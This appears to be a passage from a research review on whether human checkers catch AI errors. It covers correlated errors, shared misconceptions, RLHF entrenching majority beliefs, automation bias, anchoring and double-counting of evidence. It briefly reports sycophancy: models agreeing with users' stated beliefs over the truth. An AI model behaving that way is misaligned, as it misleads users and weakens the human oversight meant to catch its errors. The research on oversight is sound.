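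The routers failed because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 73% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The same is true of Gemini's confidence 68% of the time, and of the level of agreement among the three human raters 64% of the time.

Across the data sets on robot safety, deception and sabotage, three rules for choosing between human and AI answers all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five data sets, they jointly missed only 3% to 4%. One rule had Sonnet answer each question five times and trusted whichever source was more consistent, Sonnet or the people. The other two looked at the content of the question. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time. Its confidence tied with that of the people,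 who were right, and the first rule chose Sonnet's answer because it broke ties in the AI's favour.

Sending more questions to people did little to reduce errors. One rule sent 83 more questions to the human committees, which corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones.

A workplace reviewer faces much the same problem. If the committees had overruled Sonnet whenever they disagreed with it, they would have fixed its errors on 12.7% of the questions and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.5%.

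### When a forecaster can safely use an AI's forecast

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for the point that experiments on human-AI combinations typically don't find complementarity, where the pair does better than either member alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's models.

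Byun and Wilder suggest that these failures happen partly because people often don't know how good the AI is at the task. If a forecaster knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth and to their own, almost any new information from the AI would help. A scientist using a new model to predict experimental results doesn't know this, and may want a way to use its forecasts that is sure to help as long as the model's quality falls within some range.

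If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a method exists as long as the AI's forecasts follow the truth at least a little. If the errors are positively correlated, it exists only when

γ < δ × Var(h | θ) / Var(h)

Here θ is the true value and h is the human's forecast, scaled to be the best guess given what the human knows. δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the forecaster considers possible, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the two errors. The fraction is the share of the variation in the human's forecasts due to noise.

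For example, suppose the true values have a variance of 1 and δ is 0.5. If 40% of the variation in the human's forecasts is noise, the method can tolerate a shared error of up to 0.2. For an expert with 10% noise, the limit is 0.05. The guarantee therefore fails at a lower level of shared error when the human is a better forecaster. The result concerns the average accuracy of a combined forecast, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors a reviewer would catch.

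### Testing the correlation of 0.963

Byun and Wilder then looked at real forecasts. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the errors of expert forecasters and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963. When people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.216.

The first figure looks alarming, but it says little about whether people and the AI think alike. An error here is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast events that happen half the time. They don't read the questions, and each picks a number at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. When an event happens, both forecasts are about 50 points too low, and when it doesn't, both are about 50 points too high. The variance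 of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each person's guesses is 0.01, so the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

These two people share no beliefs, but their errors are almost perfectly correlated. The theory avoids this problem because γ compares the two forecasts among cases with the same true value. For the random guessers, γ is zero.

The ForecastBench data also look odd. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while always answering 50% would give 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 scored 0.451, but improved to 0.216 when Byun and Wilder told it to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Expert forecasts should not be this bad. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an error of 0.084 for the combined forecasts of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Either the ForecastBench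 questions were very unusual or something went wrong in matching forecasts to outcomes.

Spiro also found that the errors of three AI models on 568 Metaculus questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and described the models as a single oracle with noise. This figure has the same weakness, because Spiro subtracted the same outcomes from each model's forecasts.

The correlation of 0.216 for the survey experiments is easier to believe because the true value there is an effect size, which can vary a lot between experiments. Chance variation in the measured effects could still push the human and AI errors in the same direction. The people were much more accurate than the AI on this task, with a mean squared error of 0.010 compared with 0.029.

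Byun and Wilder tried to make the AI's errors differ more from human errors by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to predict and correct human mistakes or to avoid the reasoning that people had used. The correlation turned negative (−0.338) in only one of 12 trials, when they told the AI to give an unreasonable forecast for the survey experiments. Combining these forecasts with the human ones cut the error by about 6%.

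### Tasks that people and models find hard for different reasons

The strongest sign that people and AI models have different weaknesses comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 study by Google researchers of how reliably models do simple tasks. People were right on 76% of the mathematical and symbolic tasks and 84% of the visual ones, while the 18 models were right on 98% and 83%, respectively. Logical deduction was the hardest kind of task for people, but the models almost always solved it. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for the models.

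The researchers chose only tasks that at least one model had failed, and they tested people on more tasks than they gave the 18 models. They consider the order of the categories comparable between people and models, but not the scores.

In the study, four people tried each task, and the study kept only the tasks that at least three of them solved. The models were right on 89% of the tasks that all four people solved and 93% of those that one person missed. If people and models struggled with the same tasks, the models should have done better on the tasks that all four people solved. But the study excluded tasks that two or more people failed, which are the most likely to reveal a shared weakness.

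About half of the models' shortfall in reliability came from tasks they solved on some attempts and failed on others. These intermittent errors seem less likely than a consistent misunderstanding to coincide with a person's mistakes.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), by contrast, reports that people and language models made closely matching errors on everyday reasoning questions, and that changes in wording could lead both to make mistakes. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, one small model, Gemma 4 12B, matched individual people's answers as well as people matched each other's. Participants' accuracy was also fairly stable when they saw the questions again, so their mistakes were not just due to inattention. The difference from the Google study is plausible, since counting partly hidden objects in a photograph takes quite different abilities from completing a sentence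 about everyday life.

### Will the overlap grow as models improve?

More accurate AI models have tended to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in its group. Similarity, corrected for chance agreement, rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports more shared errors among more accurate models.

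Those models are old, but newer ones still share errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, each task had four closely related versions. In one case, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while few failed the other three. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67, after limiting the influence of extreme values. Its check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions, too few for mistakes in the key to be the main cause of the correlation.

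Even if models are becoming more like each other, they aren't necessarily becoming more like people. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made more human-like mistakes, but their own study did not include people. If a model improved mostly on questions that people find easy, its remaining errors would be on the hard ones and would overlap more with human errors. The remaining failures in the Google study are mostly on visual tasks that people find fairly easy, which would keep the overlap low.

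### What range of dependence the data support

A phi of about 0.4 is a reasonable central estimate of the correlation between human and AI errors when ordinary people answer safety questions like those Shi and colleagues used, without seeing the AI's answer. Most tasks fall between 0.1 and 0.6. The committees were wrong on roughly half to three-quarters of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The correlation looks strongest for refusing unsafe robot tasks, though this may be partly due to doubtful labels, and it is moderate for cultural knowledge, deception, puzzles and factual questions. There were too few questions on sabotage and bias to distinguish a weak correlation from none.

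When people and AI models predict the results of survey experiments, a correlation of about 0.2 between their errors is plausible. For forecasts of events, the data don't support any particular figure. People and models may well fail on different visual tasks, but nobody has shown this by comparing their errors task by task on a set that includes tasks people find hard.

None of these studies supports assuming that human and AI errors are independent in general, and none gives a figure for the overlap among professionals. A radiologist or a software engineer makes fewer mistakes than an online rater, but the robot tasks show that even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong on more than half of the AI's errors.

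## Which misconceptions and biases do language models share with their checkers?

People and AI models can get the same question wrong because it is hard or because both have learned the same false idea. When they share a false idea, they will usually give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement reveals the error.

### Popular errors in the training text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. If many web pages repeat a myth, a model that predicts web pages well will tend to repeat it too. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such answers "imitative falsehoods" and wrote 817 questions to provoke them. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, and that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis.

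The best model tested in "TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, while a human participant managed 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about glass, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

These results don't show that a checker would have missed the errors. Lin and colleagues chose questions that some people, though not necessarily most, get wrong. The 94% comes from one person, who had internet access and about two minutes per question. That person would probably have caught most of GPT-3's falsehoods, but someone checking from memory might not have.

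Those models are long obsolete. Developers now follow pretraining with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model using example answers and human ratings. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) left open whether models' human-like biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested 32 cognitive biases and found that pretraining was the main cause, while random variation in fine-tuning made only a small difference. But the fine-tuning in that study used written instructions, so the result doesn't settle how human ratings affect these biases.

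A model can also have a human-like bias that it didn't learn from human text. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that language models usually process each word using only the words before it, which makes them sensitive to the order of information regardless of their training data. People are sensitive to order too, presumably for other reasons. A checker who gives too much weight to the first item on a list may still approve a model's answer that does the same.

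### How a rater's false belief can become an approved answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often show raters two answers to a question and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

Suppose that 60% of raters believe the myth about knuckles and arthritis, and that nobody looks it up. With some invented numbers, the belief could travel like this:

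1. Before RLHF, the model gives the myth 30% of the time and the truth 70% of the time.
2. Raters compare the two answers, and 60% of them prefer the myth.
3. The reward model learns to score the myth higher. In the standard method, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41.
4. If training runs to completion, it multiplies the model's odds of giving the myth by e^(0.41/β), where β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, and the model now gives the myth 96% of the time.
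5. A checker from the same population as the raters reads the answer. There is a 60% chance that the checker believes the myth too and approves it.

The chance that the model and its checker both get this question wrong has risen from 18% (30% × 60%) to 58%. If only 40% of raters had believed the myth, the same training would have cut the model's use of it from 30% to less than 1%. Training on ratings can therefore remove misconceptions that a minority of raters hold and entrench those that a majority hold. The model becomes more accurate on many questions, but its remaining errors are the ones a similar checker is most likely to share.

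In real training, raters judge tone and length as well as facts, and a reward model generalises from many questions at once. Most of the direct evidence is about sycophancy, a related problem in which a model's answer matches the user's beliefs instead of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing rating data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one.

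Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of rating data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers cannot separate "better" from "more agreeable". But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of ratings, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Ratings seem to favour false beliefs only on some topics and in some data sets.

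Developers can also interrupt the process at the second step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in rating data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

### Do people and models choose the same wrong answer?

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared language models' wrong answers with students' on 3,202 four-option multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question. The models were from the Qwen and Llama families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

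When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% if it had picked among the three wrong options at random. The rate was 39% to 44% when Liu and colleagues had the models score each answer without seeing the alternatives, so the match depends partly on the format.

Larger models made far fewer errors, but their errors were no less like the students'. The smallest Qwen model chose the students' most common wrong answer on about 29% of all questions, and the largest did so on about 8%. As a share of each model's errors, however, these answers rose from 52% to 59%. A checker who makes the same mistakes as the students would have fewer shared errors to miss with a larger model, but the remaining errors would be no easier to catch.

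People and models may also reach the same wrong answer by relying on familiar patterns. Psychologists have long known that someone who can apply a logical rule in one setting may fail to apply it in another. Song and colleagues cite early findings of a similar "content effect" in language models, which performed worse on abstract or unfamiliar topics.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tested whether 142 people and 46 models make the same errors about everyday situations. In one item, a bowl of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models tended to get this wrong, although both did well when the soup was on the stove. In a follow-up with other foods and drinks, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so about stew. Some people may have assumed that Ali was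 about to heat the stew, in which case the shared error comes partly from interpreting an odd question the same way.

People answered 71% of the items in the main test correctly, and Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best, answered 61% correctly. Across item types, the correlation between the model's performance and people's accuracy was 0.89. When the researchers switched off parts of the model that responded to irrelevant details, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali, its answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the parts that tracked the relation itself, such as north or south, had less effect than switching off parts at random. This suggests that the human-like errors came from the model's reliance on familiar content.

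The stronger models in the study shared fewer of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both matched people less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

A model can also make the same kind of mistake as people without making it on the same tasks. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with data from more than 1,700 people on puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They searched for a short program that would reproduce each wrong answer, and found one for about half of the errors. In one puzzle, the odd shape out should turn red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. The models also tended to settle on rules that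 were too simple or fitted only some of the examples.

But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models (one of which was tested at three levels of reasoning effort). So a person could often have solved a puzzle that the model got wrong, but it is less certain that they would notice the model's error. Among the errors LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, 40% of the most accurate model's errors followed a rule that fitted some of the examples, and 7% followed a rule that fitted all of them. A checker who tried the rule on one or two examples might well approve it.

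Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in logic in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. In one problem of the type they studied, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace, but it doesn't, because Sally could have a king in either case.

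Richardson and colleagues gave 38 models 383 problems designed to provoke reasoning fallacies. Models that ranked higher with users were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were ones that a theory of human reasoning predicts (correlation 0.36). The researchers did not give the same problems to people, and the models are now old, so this is only modest evidence about today's checkers.

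### Myths and classic tests

On some well-known misconceptions, models do much better than people. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models about 50 statements, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The models endorsed 8% to 24% of the statements, compared with 51% and 63% for human participants in an earlier study.

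The correct answer on this test was always "false", which favours a model that leans towards saying no, and some items are arguable, such as the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people. Still, the gap is large. A plausible reason is that the web contains many pages debunking famous myths, but Koopman and Zuccon could not test this because they had no access to the training data.

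The advantage can shrink when users reveal their own opinion. The models generally endorsed more myths when the prompt began "I truly believe". A checker who asks a model to confirm a mistaken hunch may therefore get agreement and mistake it for independent confirmation.

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report that recent models no longer make the old errors on classic tests of cognitive bias. They tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook probability problems but 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. The models solved most famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but did more than 20% worse when the same problems appeared in disguise.

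One of the disguised problems changes the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant should switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a very valuable sheep, which the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, there was only a 50% chance that he would. Staying therefore wins two times out of three, but several models gave the famous answer and switched. A person who half remembers the puzzle could easily agree with them.

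### Which errors get past a checker?

Errors that the checker would also make weaken review the most. Some false premises cause such errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, three out of four people named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that never happened. Current models sometimes fail in a similar way. In 8% of their wrong answers, they accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle. More time or attention may not help a checker who holds the same false belief, because the answer will still look right.

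Some shared biases are invisible in any single answer. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites an experiment in which models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of standard English who said the same things. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models described them positively. A reviewer with a similar unspoken bias might find each decision reasonable, and even an unbiased reviewer might need to compare many decisions to notice the pattern.

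People might also accept errors that they would rarely make themselves. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), a model asked to recall the digits 67260827499 produced 67268827499. Under one of the study's prompts, 87% of the models' wrong sequences had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. Someone glancing at a copied account number could easily miss a single wrong digit. The doctors in the emergency department trial, who missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, may have had the same difficulty. Unlike a shared belief, this kind of error is easy to catch if the checker compares the output with the original.

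Some errors are obvious to a person, but only if they check the source material. *Humanity's First Exam* includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models get it wrong. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a task, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Errors this small are hard to notice in a written report, where "five mugs" looks as plausible as "four mugs".

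Average accuracy hides these differences because it counts every error equally. Suppose a new model halves the error rate of an old one, mainly by getting rid of obvious mistakes. With invented numbers for 1,000 answers:

| | Errors the checker shares | Errors that look right | Obvious errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checker's miss rate | 95% | 60% | 5% | |
| Old model's errors | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
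| Old model's errors missed | 19 | 12 | 3 | 34 |
| New model's errors | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| New model's errors missed | 19 | 12 | 0.5 | 31.5 |

The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the number of errors that get past the checker hardly changes. The checker is as good as before, but its conditional miss rate, the share of the model's errors that it misses, rises from 34% to 63%.

### What expertise changes

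An expert should catch more popular misconceptions than a lay reviewer, but a little training may not be enough. For comparison, Koopman and Zuccon used a study of psychology students, who still believed more than half of the myths about psychology. An earlier survey of 829 people also found that education made little difference, even for those studying psychology.

Specialists are presumably better than other reviewers at catching myths that their field has debunked, but they may be worse at catching errors that it has taught them. The belief that autistic people lack empathy, for instance, drew on early psychological research, and later work has challenged it. A clinician who trained on the older literature and a model that learned from the same texts could both repeat the claim, while someone with an autistic friend or relative might question it.

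*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that three language models made more errors about autism than 178 people in Spain did, 44.8% compared with 36.2%, and explains the difference by proposing that models inherit a profession's mistakes. The finding is doubtful because the paper's results for individual questions give an average human error rate of about 24%, not 36.2%. People's average rate of agreement with all the statements, true and false, is about 37%, so the calculation may have counted agreement with true statements as errors. The explanation is plausible, but this study is weak support for it.

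Expert raters could pass on such mistakes the same way the knuckle myth is passed on. If a company hires cardiologists to rate its model's answers and a hospital has other cardiologists check them, the ratings should remove many errors that lay raters would miss. But if most cardiologists share a mistaken belief, the training may reinforce it and the hospital's checkers may approve it. A second cardiologist would be unlikely to catch that error. The hospital would do better to compare the model's advice with what happened to patients, or to ask someone who learned about the problem from a different source.

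## What changes when the checker sees the AI's answer first?

A person and an AI with quite different weaknesses can still make the same errors if the person sees the AI's answer before deciding. In an intensive care experiment that found this effect, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated, from 1 to 10, how worried they were about the patient. They made some ratings without AI. For others, they saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, its notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

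Nurses working alone found some cases easy that the AI struggled with, but they lost this advantage when they saw the AI's estimates, according to *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by the study's own researchers. Compared with working without AI, the nurses did 53% to 67% better when its estimates were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The score measures how well the nurses' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. A fall of 100% means the ratings no longer separated them at all, and a larger fall means the nurses were less worried about the patients in danger than about the others.

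These figures are extremes from only ten cases, so they don't show how often the AI misled anyone. But shared difficulty can't explain them, because the nurses handled the same cases well without the AI. The notes on vital signs had a similar but weaker effect when shown alone.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts wrong advice, for instance by ordering a scan because the software marked a harmless blood vessel. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

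*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied errors of commission by radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. When they used the software, they had to look at its marks first. The software had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The radiologists did not know this, and Kim and colleagues had shown them five correct detections beforehand to build trust.

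The effect of the false alarms depended on experience:

| | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | Same rating with the false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they read the same scans without AI. Only the changes among the residents were statistically significant, and each group had just three people.

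A checker might also go along with an AI without believing it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the software marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. The software would then influence their decision even though their private judgement was still independent of it.

Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no advice to question. Many of the radiologists assumed that the software had been tuned to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. All three groups read faster with the software, and the average reading time fell about 24%, from 179 to 136 seconds. That may be a gain in efficiency, but it may also mean that the radiologists searched the unmarked areas less thoroughly.

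Assuming a scan is clear when the software marks nothing is nearly always right, which makes the habit hard to break. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose software screens 1,000 people and finds 19 of the 20 aneurysms. A reader who never searches the unmarked scans will be wrong about only one, but no one else will catch that aneurysm. Unaided, the radiologists in the study found 88% of the aneurysms. If equally good readers searched only half of the unmarked scans, they would find 44% of the aneurysms the software missed, even if those were no harder to see than the rest.

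### Anchoring on a number

A checker can also be misled without accepting the AI's answer outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then estimated the same images two weeks later with an AI's prediction on screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

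Researchers often measure anchoring by how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The experts still moved towards the AI when its prediction was worse than their own estimate, but they moved less.

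This matters most near a cutoff. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose the true figure is 20%, and the pathologist correctly estimates 20% but the AI predicts 36%. A pathologist who moves 44% of the way towards the AI's figure arrives at about 27% and wrongly accepts the sample, so the test may miss a mutation.

Rosbach and colleagues counted 67 cases in which an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. In 29 of them the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates made with AI. The chance that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement must be higher, because the AI was often right. For example, if the AI was on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, it could have overturned at most 140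 correct judgements, and the 38 would be at least 27% of those.

Some of the 38 may have been due to ordinary variation, since nobody estimated the images twice without AI. People who make the same difficult estimate two weeks apart will sometimes give answers on different sides of a cutoff.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. But the experts' average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. The weight they gave the AI's advice also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, which suggests that people rely more on advice when they have less time. A countdown imperfectly imitates a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from waiting cases.

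Moving towards the AI's answer is often sensible. If the person's and the AI's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them is the best policy and cuts the typical error by 29%. But the average contains half of the AI's error, so its correlation with that error is 0.71, compared with zero for the person's own estimate. The final answer is more accurate, but it is no longer an independent check on the AI.

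### Why contrary evidence may not help

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether checkers learn from experience when to distrust an AI, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

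The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
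| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians reasonably followed the labels at first, because they had no other information about the patients. But following them produced misleading evidence. With the useful drug, the treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The label seemed to predict recovery only because the physicians had treated more of the patients who carried it. To discover the mistake, they had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

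In the second experiment, the labels explain why the physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for one group than for the other. The experiment doesn't show that the AI made physicians believe in a useless drug, because there was no group without labels and people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues also caution that real doctors know much more about their patients, and that physicians might have paid more attention to the outcomes if told the AI was experimental.

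### Counting the same evidence twice

When a checker and an AI agree, the checker becomes more confident. That confidence should rise less if both relied on the same evidence. The mistake of treating overlapping evidence as separate is called correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy people are far more common. If both do and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

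If the doctor and the AI rely on the same blood test and always give the same answer, the second flag adds nothing, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. With partial overlap, the chance is somewhere in between. For example, it is about 17% if the doctor also flags 85% of the sick people whom the AI correctly flags and 30% of the healthy people whom it wrongly flags. A doctor who assumes independence will put the chance at 83% in all of these cases.

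Amin and colleagues build a general model in which the person and the AI each combine many small pieces of evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If people used the advice perfectly, it could never make their estimates worse on average. For people who count the shared evidence twice, advice always helps if λ is below one half. Above one half, it does harm unless the AI is accurate enough for its new information to outweigh the double-counting.

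In one numerical example of the model, a person working alone has an average squared error of 0.50. They then get advice from an AI that has half as much evidence as they do, and they already know three-quarters of the AI's evidence. Using the advice perfectly would reduce the error to 0.49. Counting the shared evidence twice raises it to 0.52, while the person believes it has fallen to 0.40.

There is good evidence that doctors make this mistake. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. In one part of the experiment, they saw both an AI's prediction and the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test. Some doctors were told that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and others that it had not. Both groups changed their beliefs by almost the same amount.

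The mistake also affected treatment. When doctors saw a positive dipstick result alongside a positive AI prediction that had already factored it in, they prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as when they saw the same prediction alone. These were low-risk patients who seldom got antibiotics, so the increase started from a low base.

Human review can fail as a safety layer when a checker who has made the same error as the AI takes their agreement as proof that the answer is correct and stops looking.

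### Advice usually helps on average

Most of the evidence suggests that people who follow the AI usually do better, because the AI is usually right. The pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, although practice may explain part of the gain. In the aneurysm study, the residents found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software.

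*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* reports a similar trade-off for junior physicians classifying deposits in neck arteries. With a language model's help, their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found that feedback helped radiographers judge X-rays of arms and hands except when the AI was wrong, which is the only time a checker is needed to stop the AI's errors.

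A pilot study of family doctors diagnosing skin lesions, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), provides rough estimates of both effects. The doctors made a diagnosis, saw advice presented as an AI's, and could then change their answer. On everyday cases, correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, many doctors abandoned a correct initial diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

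Suppose that an AI with these effects is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and that doctors working alone would get 73.6% right whether or not the AI does:

| | Doctors right alone | Doctors right with advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (900 cases) | 662 | 781 |
| AI wrong (100 cases) | 74 | 50 |
| All (1,000 cases) | 736 | 831 |

Overall accuracy rises from about 74% to 83%, but the checker's miss rate when the AI is wrong rises from 26% to 50%. With these figures, the AI's advice improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 65% of the time.

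The reply is therefore a good argument for giving doctors the advice if all mistakes are equally serious. It doesn't justify treating the doctor as an independent safety layer, because the doctors let through 50 of the AI's errors, not the 26 that their unaided error rate would predict. The average is also less reassuring if the AI's errors, such as telling a nurse that a patient in danger is stable, are more dangerous than the errors it prevents.

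### When people rely too little on advice

People don't always follow an AI. In the main part of their experiment, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich told some doctors that a test result came from an AI and others that it came from a dipstick. Both tests detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of uninfected patients, so the two groups should have responded the same way, but the AI group changed their beliefs 41% less. About a third of the AI group barely reacted to the result in most cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group.

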